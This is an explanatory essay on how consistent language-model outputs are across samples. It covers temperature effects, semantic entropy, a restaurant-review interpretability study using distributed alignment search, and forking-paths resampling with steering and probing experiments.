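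Lowering the temperature can even change which value is in the majority. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* (Stewart, 2016) gives the example of a model that has learned someone's replies to "What day of the week is it?". The model answers "I don't know" 30% of the time and names each of the seven days 10% of the time, so 70% of its replies name a day. At a low enough temperature, most of its replies would be "I don't know".

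A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. "I don't know" goes from 0.3 to 0.09 and each day from 0.1 to 0.01. Rescaling gives 56% for "I don't know" and 44% for all the days together. Stewart's alternative is to sample the category of answer first, knowing or not knowing, and then the words. Squaring the category probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.49 and 0.09, so after rescaling the model names a day 84% of the time.

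| Temperature | Names a day, sampling words directly | Pairwise agreement on whether it names a day | Names a day, sampling the category first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 51% | 84% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With direct sampling, as the temperature is lowered, agreement first falls and then rises to 100% on the answer that was in the minority at temperature 1. Something similar could happen with restaurant reviews if favourable ones had many different openings and hostile ones nearly always began with "Sadly". A model that usually writes favourable reviews might then write only hostile ones under greedy decoding.

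Stewart's method sorts single words into categories that someone has to define, and Stewart saw no clear way to extend it to the meaning of whole sentences. A test of consistency should sample at the temperature people will use with the model, then repeat the count at one or two others.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers can count favourable and hostile reviews because they chose those two labels in advance. Open questions have no preset labels, and a model may word the same answer in many ways, so counting exact wordings can make the model look less consistent than it is.

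*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example in which a medical model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After a harmless rewording of the prompt, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase has changed, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their total probability is 0.60 both times.

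*Semantic entropy* applies this grouping to sampled answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They had a second language model check whether each answer implied the other, and put two answers in the same group if both implications held. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The entropy formula then runs over groups instead of wordings:

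SE = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

P(group) is estimated from the probabilities of the sampled answers or, more simply, from the fraction of answers in the group. With two groups and base-2 logarithms, the entropy is the H(p) of a yes-or-no attribute, so a 6–4 split has 0.97 bits and a unanimous set has 0.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next. They scored each method by how often it assigned higher uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one; guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over wordings scored 0.691. Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time.

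Grouping the answers requires judgement. In one example, the method separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year, and so overstated the uncertainty. It would work even less well on restaurant reviews, because two favourable reviews that praise different dishes don't imply each other. Sorting them by sentiment requires much broader groups, so the researcher again needs a classifier.

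Small samples also make estimates of semantic entropy too low, because they can miss rare meanings. For ten fair coin tosses, the simpler version averages 0.92 bits instead of 1. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the shortfall on five models and adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The method relies on how many species appear only once. If ten answers contain five meanings and three of those appear once, the basic formula estimates 5 × 10 / (10 − 3), or about seven meanings in all. The paper's adjusted entropy was closer to a reference value from 100 samples. No correction removes the bias in every case, because entropy has no unbiased estimator in general (*SENECA*, 2026).

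Semantic entropy now compares less well with other methods of detecting errors. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets, using five sampled answers instead of ten. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable a single answer's tokens are, in 25 of the 30 combinations of task type and model with results for both. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 62.5%, perplexity scored 76.0%, and the best method that read the model's activations scored 82.0%. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) still describes methods that compare several samples as the state of the art on several benchmarks.

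This comparison tests how well methods detect false answers. Semantic entropy is still a reasonable measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, whether or not that variation predicts mistakes.

### High consistency without a single decision

Suppose a model works like the one that writes nine independent remarks, but makes 100 word choices instead, each favourable with probability 0.6. No part of this model computes an overall opinion, yet about 97% of its reviews are favourable, and a set of ten reviews is unanimous about three times in four.

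The small bias in each choice adds up. With a single choice, 60% of reviews would be favourable. With nine choices the figure is 73%, and with 25 it is 85%. The count of favourable reviews alone would suggest that the prompt determines the sentiment of the 100-choice reviews, but a search for one internal decision would fail because the sentiment comes from many separate choices.

Labelling the individual choices would help to identify such a model, because most of its reviews would contain between 50 and 70 favourable choices. A model that first chose to write a favourable review would probably include far fewer complaints. Resampling from the middle of a text that already contains some complaints would be a stronger test.

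Consistency also doesn't show when a model settled an attribute. A model that works out a long sum in a chain of thought may reach the same total in every run by slightly different routes, even if its activations didn't contain the total at the end of the prompt.

A repeatable answer may also reflect an irrelevant feature of the prompt, such as the order of the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests in which 30 models chose between options with different time horizons, presented in both orders. In the worst cases, the answer stayed the same in fewer than 10% of the prompt pairs. A model that always picks the first option would look perfectly consistent to anyone who repeated the prompt in only one order.

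### How stable are stated preferences?

Researchers who study models' values and preferences face the same difficulties. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens (here a made-up currency) or nothing with equal probability, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They presented each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times at temperature 1 and used the answers to estimate the sure amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble.

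The estimate had a standard deviation of 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. This makes Opus 5 the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Rewording the prompt or reordering the options also changed Opus 5's estimate by about a token, but barely changed the other three.

Mikaelson and colleagues doubt that this stability reflects a settled attitude to risk. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and a model that calculates this will give the same answer every time, however the question is worded. In support, they found that older OpenAI models came closer to the calculated answer when they could reason in writing or see all the sure amounts together. The stable answers also did not generalise. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10, but gave up about 8%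 of the average value to avoid the risk when it was worth $10 million.

Models also gave stable answers without calculating averages. When the prompt said a low result would have a drastic consequence, such as closing a bridge, models answered cautiously, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their answers. Their answers varied much more when the prompt left open whether to maximise a quantity or show restraint. The researchers tentatively suggest that answers are stable when one rule clearly applies. Following a single rule is closer to what people mean by a decision than making 100 separate word choices, but the rule may come entirely from the prompt.

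Libert and colleagues found more variation in moral dilemmas. They tested nine models in three simulated jobs, with 100 runs of each ambiguous prompt at temperature 0.7. In one job, an assistant at a financial company either tells a customer what its data policy says or merely links to the policy. They scored decisiveness as

D = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

which is twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so a coin toss scores 0 and unanimity 1. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20, which corresponds to a disclosure rate between about 28% and 72%. Of the others, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed, and Kimi K2.6 withheld the details 85% to 90% of the time.

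A low score can come from differences in wording rather than from sampling, because Libert and colleagues pooled five wordings of each dilemma before computing D. If three wordings always led to disclosure and two never did, the pooled rate would be 60% and D would be 0.04, even though the verdict never varied between runs of the same wording. Wording did have large effects, and in the most extreme case it changed a model's verdict rate by 99 percentage points. The published scores for Llama 3.3 in the financial job make it possible to separate the two sources. About four-fifths of the variation in its verdicts occurred between runs of the same wording, and therefore came from sampling.

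*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) is closer to the case of reviews because it examined long answers. It sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.9 and compared how they ranked the values they expressed. Models were more consistent after alignment training, which adjusts them to human preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Neither result shows whether the preferences come from one internal choice or from many small leanings.

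### Low consistency with something represented

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. An example from Farquhar and colleagues suggests why this doesn't follow. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Suppose that when the network reaches the final letter, it gives "C" a probability of 0.6 and "D" 0.4. Ten answers will split roughly six to four, even though in every run the network has narrowed the target down to two variants of one protein and given the correct one the higher probability.

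Temperature acts only on the scores the network has already computed for the next token. Raising it from 0 to 0.6 therefore didn't change what the network represented at the end of the prompt, even though it cut the pairwise agreement between DeepSeek V3.1's trading runs from 90% to 50%.

Libert and colleagues consider two explanations for the unstable verdicts in their own dilemmas. Competing objectives and the wording of the prompt may obscure an underlying policy, or the models may have no policy beyond the verdicts themselves. Both explanations fit the data, but they require different remedies. Running each prompt more often would make the verdict rates more precise but wouldn't help decide between the explanations.

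## The restaurant-review study

Zur's project at the Pr(Ai)2R Group examined the activations of a model that wrote restaurant reviews, rather than only counting its outputs. The project is small and unpublished. It probably dates from 2024, because it uses a model released that April, and Zur's website describes the research in the past tense alongside news from that August and September.

### From stories to reviews

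Zur first planned to collect pairs of short stories that differed in one trait of the main character, such as strong Tom and smart Tom, and to copy activations between runs until the trait carried over. When the prompt said that Tom was strong, ChatGPT kept calling him "strong" and "powerful". The stories improved when the prompt instead included an earlier chapter in which Tom lifts a heavy stone to find treasure. But Zur would have had to check the name, trait, setting, problem and ending of every story, and it was unclear whether a trait can change while everything else stays the same.

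For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had already built suitable pairs from restaurant reviews. They paid people to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit changed the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive or negative, or removed it, and left the rest the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The final collection had 15,089 texts, each labelled by five people. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal.

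Researchers had used these reviews as inputs to sentiment classifiers, for instance in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which Zur co-wrote. Zur now treated them as examples of what a model might write. The attribute was sentiment towards the service, which is only part of a review's overall sentiment. In CEBaB, changing the service from bad to good raised the overall rating by about one star on a five-star scale.

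### An earlier review as a cue

The study used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights. Zur had ruled out explicit instructions, so the prompt contained a review of one restaurant and a request to review another with the same sentiments. The first review conveyed those sentiments, much as Tom's earlier chapter had conveyed his strength.

To make Phi-3-mini follow this cue, Zur fine-tuned it, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The examples were reviews whose sentiment towards each aspect matched the earlier review in the prompt. Zur then checked the result on prompts held out of training:

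1. The model wrote ten reviews for each prompt.
2. A classifier labelled each review's sentiment towards the service. Zur had trained it on CEBaB, starting from RoBERTa, an older language model often used for sorting text.
3. Zur measured the consistency of the ten reviews.
4. Zur measured accuracy by whether the most common sentiment matched that of the earlier review.

Fine-tuning raised consistency, though not to 100%. Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from the classifier. When Abraham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to label aspects, it scored 0.88 to 0.90 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy, for text written by people. Zur's classifier labeled text written by a model, so its error rate could differ.

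Accuracy and consistency were strongly correlated. High accuracy makes high consistency almost inevitable, since reviews that all match the cue also match each other. But a model that praised the service whatever the prompt said would be perfectly consistent while matching only the favourable cues. The correlation therefore suggests that the tuned model was consistent because it followed the earlier review rather than because it had a fixed habit.

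### Sentiment at the end of the prompt

Zur next trained a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, to predict at each layer and token of the prompt how the coming review would treat the service. On held-out prompts, this information reached the last token of the prompt around the middle layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a similar movement by copying activations in a smaller model, where the sentiment of a film review passed from two emotive words to the final word of the prompt.

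The last token matters because the network computes the probabilities for the review's first word there. So information about the service was available before the sampler had drawn any tokens, though it could show only which sentiment was more likely.

It is also unclear whether the probe detected the model's own leaning or the sentiment of the earlier review. The model usually followed the earlier review, so a probe that merely detected a complaint about the waiter in the prompt would also have predicted the new review well. Prompts where most of the ten new reviews contradicted the earlier one can separate these explanations. On those prompts, the probe's predictions should match the new reviews if it detected the model's leaning, and the earlier review if it detected that review's sentiment. Zur does not describe such a comparison.

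### Distributed alignment search

Zur then used interchange interventions to test whether the network uses the information the probe found. It is hard to know which part of the activations to swap. The activations at one token of Phi-3-mini are a list of about 3,000 numbers, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that networks often spread a concept across overlapping combinations of such numbers.

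*Distributed alignment search* learns which combinations to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and how many dimensions to swap.
2. Run the base prompt and the source prompt, and record the activations of both at that place.
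3. Rotate both lists of numbers, so that each new axis is a mixture of the original numbers.
4. On the chosen axes, replace the base run's values with the source run's.
5. Rotate back and let the base run continue.
6. Compare the output with the one the swap should produce, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. After training on many pairs, count how often the swap gives the intended result on new pairs. This share is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

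A two-number example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation helps. A small network should give an output above zero, meaning "true", only if both its inputs are true. Its two internal numbers mix the inputs, as if the axes of a graph had been turned by 20 degrees. The base inputs are false and true, and the source inputs are both true, so transplanting the first input from the source to the base should change the answer to "true". Replacing the first internal number with the source's raises the output from −1.2 to −0.26, which still means "false". If the researcher first turns the axes back by 20 degrees, the same kind of swap raises the output to 0.08, which means "true".

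In Zur's version, the base and source prompts contained earlier reviews of different restaurants. The intended output was a CEBaB review that kept the details of the base example but took its opinion of the service from the source. The search minimised cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to each token of the intended text.

This is a weak training signal because most words in a review have nothing to do with the service. The usual form of this loss also gives the network the intended text before each token it has to predict, so once that text contains "rude", the network can predict further complaints without the swap. Most of the useful signal therefore comes from the few words that first reveal the opinion. Zur suggested contrasting a positive and a negative version of the review instead, which would concentrate the loss on the words that differ.

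The loss nevertheless fell during training. On held-out examples, excluding those with unknown sentiment, the swap produced the intended sentiment 40% of the time. Zur called this "not too shabby", given that the model was "only consistent 60% of the time to begin with".

### What the two percentages mean

Zur's text does not specify what the 60% measures. If it is the average majority share among ten reviews, the reviews were no more consistent than coin tosses, which average about 62%. If it is the share of pairs that agree, it corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28 between two labels. If it is the share of prompts for which all ten reviews agreed, the model was very consistent on most prompts.

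Whether 40% is better than guessing depends on how Zur counted reviews that did not mention the service. If Zur left them out, a random guess between positive and negative would be right 50% of the time, and the swap did worse than that. But Zur may have left out only the cases where the *intended* sentiment was unknown, and counted a review as a failure if it did not mention the service. The three labels are about equally common for service in CEBaB (4,045 positive, 4,098 negative and 3,877 unknown), so guessing at those rates would succeed about a third of the time, and 40% would be slightly better.

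Guessing may not be the right comparison either, because a swap that does nothing leaves the model following its own prompt. Suppose the model matches the earlier review's opinion of the service 60% of the time, contradicts it 20% of the time and leaves the service out 20% of the time. The score then depends on how the researcher chose the pairs and counted the reviews that left the service out:

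| Sentiments of base and source | Reviews that leave out the service | Score if the swap does nothing | Score if the swap transfers the cue fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | Count as failures | 20% | 60% |
| Always opposite | Dropped | 25% | 75% |
| Paired at random | Count as failures | 40% | 60% |
| Paired at random | Dropped | 50% | 75% |

A result of 40% would be half the possible effect in the first row and no effect in the third. Opposite pairs are the natural choice given CEBaB's edits, but Zur does not confirm that the test used them. Scoring the same pairs without the swap would remove most of the doubt.

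### Could the search have created the effect?

Even a clear success would need a further check, because a learned swap can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen. The search may combine two directions: one that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant one that could affect the output but normally stays the same. Swapping the combination then activates the dormant direction.

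Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search with the same kind of loss that Zur used. They compared each learned swap with copying *all* the activations at the same place, which involves no learning. In six small models, the learned swap moved the output significantly further at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one film review, copying everything at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the whole input, while swapping only the learned part had 86%. The learned part can have a larger effect than the full copy when the rest of the activations push the output the other way. Training with cross-entropy favours such parts because the loss keeps falling as the effect grows.

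These measurements were of a single next word, so the figures may not apply to whole reviews. Still, copying everything at the last prompt token would have been a useful baseline for the 40%, and Zur doesn't mention testing this.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the search use any transformation, however complicated. The search reached 100% interchange accuracy on a grammatical task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Limiting the search to rotations, as the standard method does, makes such a false match much harder to find but not impossible. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations did not raise the score on small random networks, but did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

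*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that the method achieves the highest accuracy on benchmarks for locating concepts in networks. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that it beats copying everything on one of those benchmarks because its loss rewards larger effects, not because it finds a better location.

### Choosing or matching

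Zur gives two reasons for saying that the tuned model makes a decision: its reviews are consistent, and the prompt doesn't state the sentiment. The second reason is weak. A prompt that contains a complaint about a rude waiter and asks for the same sentiments specifies the answer almost as firmly as a direct instruction. The user has still chosen the sentiment, even though the network has to infer it from the wording rather than copy a word. The swapped activations may simply encode the opinion of the service expressed in the earlier review.

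Geiger and colleagues found a similar problem in a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their search seemed to find a stored relation between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal", with 100% interchange accuracy. A second search then split this "relation" almost perfectly into two parts, each recording the identity of one word, so the network had stored the two words but not yet computed the relation between them.

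Another difficulty is that fine-tuning may have created the mechanism the search found. Zur needed a consistent model before the search made sense, and obtained one by rewarding the model for matching the earlier review. Geiger and colleagues also trained their networks before analysing them, but they were asking *how* a network solves a task it has learned. Zur originally asked whether a model chooses a sentiment when nobody has told it which to choose, and results from a model trained to follow cues can't show whether it did so before that training.

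A stronger test would apply the same swap to prompts with no earlier review, such as the plain request for a review of the Harbour Grill. If the swap also changed the odds of a complaint about the service for these prompts, the activations it replaces would be doing more than recording a cue.

### The luck of the draw

Zur's write-up ends with open questions, including how many of a model's decisions come from its internal computations and how many from the "luck of the draw". For sentiment, ten reviews per prompt are enough for a first estimate of this split. Suppose half the cues are favourable, every review expresses an opinion of the service, and the model follows the cue 75% of the time on every prompt. The probability of a favourable opinion is then 0.75 for half the prompts and 0.25 for the rest. Differences between prompts account for 25% of the variance in sentiment, and token draws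 for the other 75%. If the model followed the cue 95% of the time, the prompts' share would rise to 81%.

This split cannot show which words made the difference in a particular review. Zur suggested that searching the possible samples could complement research on activations, and later worked with Bigelow and others on resampling texts from partway through.

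## Resampling from the middle of a text

Running one prompt many times shows how often a model praises a restaurant, but not which words turned a particular review hostile. To find those words, a researcher can cut the finished review partway through, have the model continue from there many times, and count the favourable endings. Repeating this after every word gives an estimate of pₜ, the chance of a favourable review given the text so far.

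### One review, two models

Suppose two models write the same hostile review of the Harbour Grill. A researcher cuts the review after each sentence and samples 100 continuations from each cut.

| Last sentence kept | Favourable endings, model A | Favourable endings, model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 50 | 50 |
| "We went to the Harbour Grill on Friday." | 51 | 49 |
| "The view was lovely." | 52 | 58 |
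| "Our table, however, was not ready." | 9 | 44 |
| "The soup came lukewarm." | 6 | 27 |
| "The waiter forgot our wine." | 2 | 11 |
| "We won't be back." | 0 | 0 |

Model A's review turned hostile abruptly, at the sentence about the table. In model B's review, the drop at that sentence was only 14 points, and each later sentence brought a further drop of 11 to 17 points. Because the change was gradual, no single sentence stands out as the point where the choice happened.

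With 100 continuations per cut, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. Model A's fall of 43 points is far too large to be due to chance, but model B's fall of 14 points is only two standard errors. With 20 continuations per cut, the standard error would be 16 points, and model B's gentle slope could easily look like a series of jumps.

The researcher can then examine individual tokens within the sentence. Suppose that after "Our table", model A gives "was" a probability of 60%, a comma 30% and "had" 10%. Continuations are favourable 78% of the time after "was", 10% after the comma and 25% after "had". The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.52, the same as the favourable rate before the sentence began. The forking token was the comma, which is not unfavourable in itself but leads to "however".

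### Forking Paths Analysis

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Generate one text, the *base path*, usually by greedy decoding, and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
2. At each position, list up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%.
3. Put each of these tokens in place and sample 30 continuations from it.
4. Have a second language model extract the outcome of every continuation, such as its final answer.
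5. Compute an outcome distribution for each token, then average these distributions, weighted by the token probabilities.
6. Search the resulting series for sudden changes.

The average from step 5, written oₜ, is the outcome distribution just before the token at position t. As printed, the paper's formula for oₜ also weights each continuation by its own probability. Sampling already makes likely continuations more frequent, so the formula counts each continuation's probability twice, and a few short, probable continuations could outweigh the rest.

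For step 6, the researchers measured how far each oₜ lies from the distribution at the start of the text. They fitted straight lines to this distance, allowing breaks between them, and accepted a *change point* when a series with breaks was at least nine times as probable as one without. A single distance is easy to model, but it discards the direction of the change. If a review starts with a 50% chance of being favourable, a sudden swing from 90% to 10% doesn't change the distance.

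A second analysis examined alternatives to the tokens on the base path. At each position, the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that would lead to a clearly different outcome distribution, then computed the chance of avoiding every such token to the end of the text. Even if the chance of such a token were 1% at each of 100 positions, just 37% of runs would avoid them all.

### Forks in GPT-3.5

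The study covered 30 texts for each of seven tasks.

| Task | Texts with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Short stories with two permitted endings | 7% |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 0% |

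In one HotpotQA text, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the base path named Mia Sara. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. That answer started at about 40%, but someone who looked only at the last token would have seen almost 100% confidence in it.

Some forks were less obvious. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Other forks hardly involved the reasoning. In a physics question, the outcome changed when the model wrote the first digit of its answer, which had a 54% chance of being "9" and a 29% chance of being "8".

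The stories are the closest of the seven tasks to restaurant reviews, and they had few change points. Their endings did not necessarily develop gradually, because in most texts without a change point, across all the tasks, one outcome was dominant from the beginning. The analysis of alternatives suggested that outcomes were less settled, since the average chance of avoiding every diverting token was between 13% and 33% for all seven tasks. Some of those diversions may be noise, because each token had only 30 continuations.

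The paper suggests that people usually plan what they say to some degree, whereas language models may "truly decide what to say next on the fly". Forks alone can't show this, because a model that had outlined both outcomes in advance would fork too.

The main drawback is that the method generates about a million tokens per text. A text of 200 tokens with an average of 1.6 candidates per position needs 320 sets of 30 continuations, and each continuation averages 100 tokens, for a total of 960,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text doubles both the number of positions and the average length of the continuations, so it quadruples the total. Each text cost about $2 at GPT-3.5's prices, which is why the study was limited to 30 texts per task.

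### Real forks and false ones

*Forking Fast* used 1.77 billion tokens on 100 exam questions to measure how much of the movement in such curves is real. It tested two 8-billion-parameter models with 200 continuations per candidate token or sentence, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The difference between independent sets of continuations from the same prefix was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of continuations, as it would be for pure sampling error, so quadrupling that number halves the noise.

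The study also describes a method that first locates the sudden changes and then averages neighbouring positions between them. This needs about a quarter of the computation and is just as accurate around forks, except at the largest ones, where it did slightly worse than the raw data. Skipping positions is riskier. With 30 continuations, the average error near forks rose from 7 percentage points when the researchers sampled at every fourth token to 16 at every sixteenth, where they in effect missed the fork.

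Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for tokens at which a model's chance of solving a math problem drops sharply. They sampled 64 continuations at each position in seven small models' solutions to 230 problems, which took 4,047 hours on A100 processors. They counted a token as a *cliff* if the estimated chance of a correct answer fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. They found 709 cliffs, but only 202 when they raised the 0.1 to 0.2.

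Many of these cliffs have a large effect. In Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems, fresh continuations from just before the first cliff were right 60% of the time, compared with 23% from just after it.

Roughly 200 of the 709 cliffs must be sampling errors. Ko and colleagues call these cliffs deterministic, meaning that the model gave the token a probability above 99%. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so a token this probable can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point. But a measured fall counts as a cliff only if it is at least 18 points. Even a test with a low error rate gives many false positives when applied to every token of 1,610 solutions.

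In Ko and colleagues' training experiments, teaching models to avoid cliff tokens helped least when the cliffs were deterministic. They attribute this to near-certain tokens being hard to shift, but we'd also expect it if those tokens did no harm.

The same bound could reduce the resampling needed to find forks. Between 64% and 78% of the tokens in these solutions were near-certain choices of this kind, and a researcher could skip all of them. The remaining positions still need resampling, because uncertainty about a token is often uncertainty about wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of uncertainty between "company" and "company's".

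Stopping each continuation early also saves money, but it can create false jumps. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) limited continuations to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Success may then rise sharply partway through a solution only because the remaining work now fits within the limit. Bulut compared continuations with fresh attempts that were allowed the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model had a jump that a fresh start with a larger allowance could not account for.

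### Steering before and after the fork

Zur, Geiger, Lubana and Bigelow tested whether forks in the text correspond to anything in the activations, and presented the results at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. Their main example was the bookseller's sum, in which Llama-3.2 3B Instruct wrote "loss" at token 114 and so missed the correct answer, a 3% profit.

They first built a steering vector for the correct answer by taking the difference in average activations between 500 solutions that ended with "3% profit" and 500 that didn't. They compared vectors from different tokens and layers and kept the one that best separated correct from incorrect held-out solutions. That vector came from token 200 in layer 12 and classified about 80% of them correctly.

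Zur and colleagues then went through the base path token by token. At each position they sampled 10 continuations, adding the vector to the activations there and at every new token. They defined steering success as the share of continuations that reached "3% profit" minus the share that would have reached it without steering.

Steering worked fairly well up to token 114, then abruptly almost stopped working. Across positions, its success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of the correct answer without steering, both on logarithmic scales. The correlation averaged 0.64 over four questions. The researchers conclude that models are easiest to steer while they are still uncertain.

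The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, despite the striking drop at "loss", because positions in one text are not independent observations. Two curves that both fall at token 114 and stay low will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated, so the effective sample size is closer to four than to several hundred. The researchers had also picked questions on which the most common answer appeared only 40% to 60% of the time, because resampling took a lot of compute and there is little to study when the model is confident in its answer. Estimating from ten continuations per position adds an error of up to 16 points.

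The correlation is also with the probability of one answer, which isn't the same as uncertainty. A model that would reach "3% profit" 95% of the time is nearly certain, and steering could raise that probability by at most 5 percentage points.

By token 200, as the researchers point out, the solution has usually stated its answer, so the vector may represent the answer already in the text, such as "3% profit", instead of a choice still to come. Once the model has written "loss", steering it to the correct answer also requires it to contradict its own text. Steering might fail for that reason alone, even if the activations contain no separate commitment to an answer.

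### Predicting the odds from activations

In a second experiment, Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token from Llama's activations at that token. A good probe would replace millions of sampled tokens with one reading. They used ten algebra problems from AQuA and measured the error with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero for a perfect forecast:

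error = Σ (true probability) × log(true probability / predicted probability)

The best probe on Llama's activations had an error of 0.11, compared with 1.53 for always predicting equal chances and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. For scale, if one of two possible outcomes has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 47% has an error of 0.11 in natural logarithms.

The probe could achieve a low error using only information that is visible in the text. The text so far may say "the loss is", for example, and any competent reader could predict the answer from that. To check for this, the researchers had a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, read the same text, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Llama's outcomes. The error was 0.19 at the same layer, equivalent to a forecast of about 40% in the example. The text alone accounts for most of the original probe's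 success, but the lower error of 0.11 with Llama's own activations suggests that they contain additional information about what Llama will do.

The control is sensible because both models process exactly the same text, but it would be decisive only if they extracted information from it equally well. Gemma is smaller and was trained differently, so it may miss an arithmetic slip whose consequences a better model could infer from the text. Its activations could also be harder for a linear probe to use. A stronger test would run the comparison in both directions. If each model's activations predicted its own outcomes better than the other model's activations did, a difference in quality couldn't explain the result. Using a much more capable model in place of Gemma would also help.

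A bigger problem is that the researchers tested the probes on held-out token positions from the same ten texts they had trained on. Neighbouring tokens share almost their whole prefix, and *Forking Fast* found that the outcome distribution barely changes between forks. A probe trained on tokens 60 and 62 could therefore predict the distribution at token 61 well just by recognising the passage. This would lower the error for both models, and it might lower Llama's more if its activations happen to distinguish the passages more clearly.

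Bulut shows how much a related shortcut can inflate a probe's score. A probe on the fourth token of a small reasoning model's solutions seemed to predict whether they would succeed, scoring 0.849, where 0.5 is chance. When Bulut compared only solutions to the same problem, the score fell to 0.496. The probe had learned to recognise hard problems and could not predict which attempts at the same problem would succeed.

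For outcome distributions, a fair test would hold out whole problems from training, so that the probe can't do well just by matching a passage to its training data. The test should also check whether the predictions follow the rises and falls within each new text, since predicting a single average for each problem could already give a low error. Ten problems are too few for this test.

### From tokens to sentences

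Reasoning models write chains of thought with thousands of tokens, so resampling at every token takes a lot of compute. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled at sentences instead. They took 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, by DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B to ten hard mathematics problems and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence.

Resampling a sentence often produces the same thought in other words, which reveals little about the sentence's importance. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only replacements with a clearly different meaning, and compared the final answers that followed them with those that followed the original sentence. Replacing sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers most. Replacing calculations changed them less, since a plan often makes the later calculation almost inevitable.

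One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially on course to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal.

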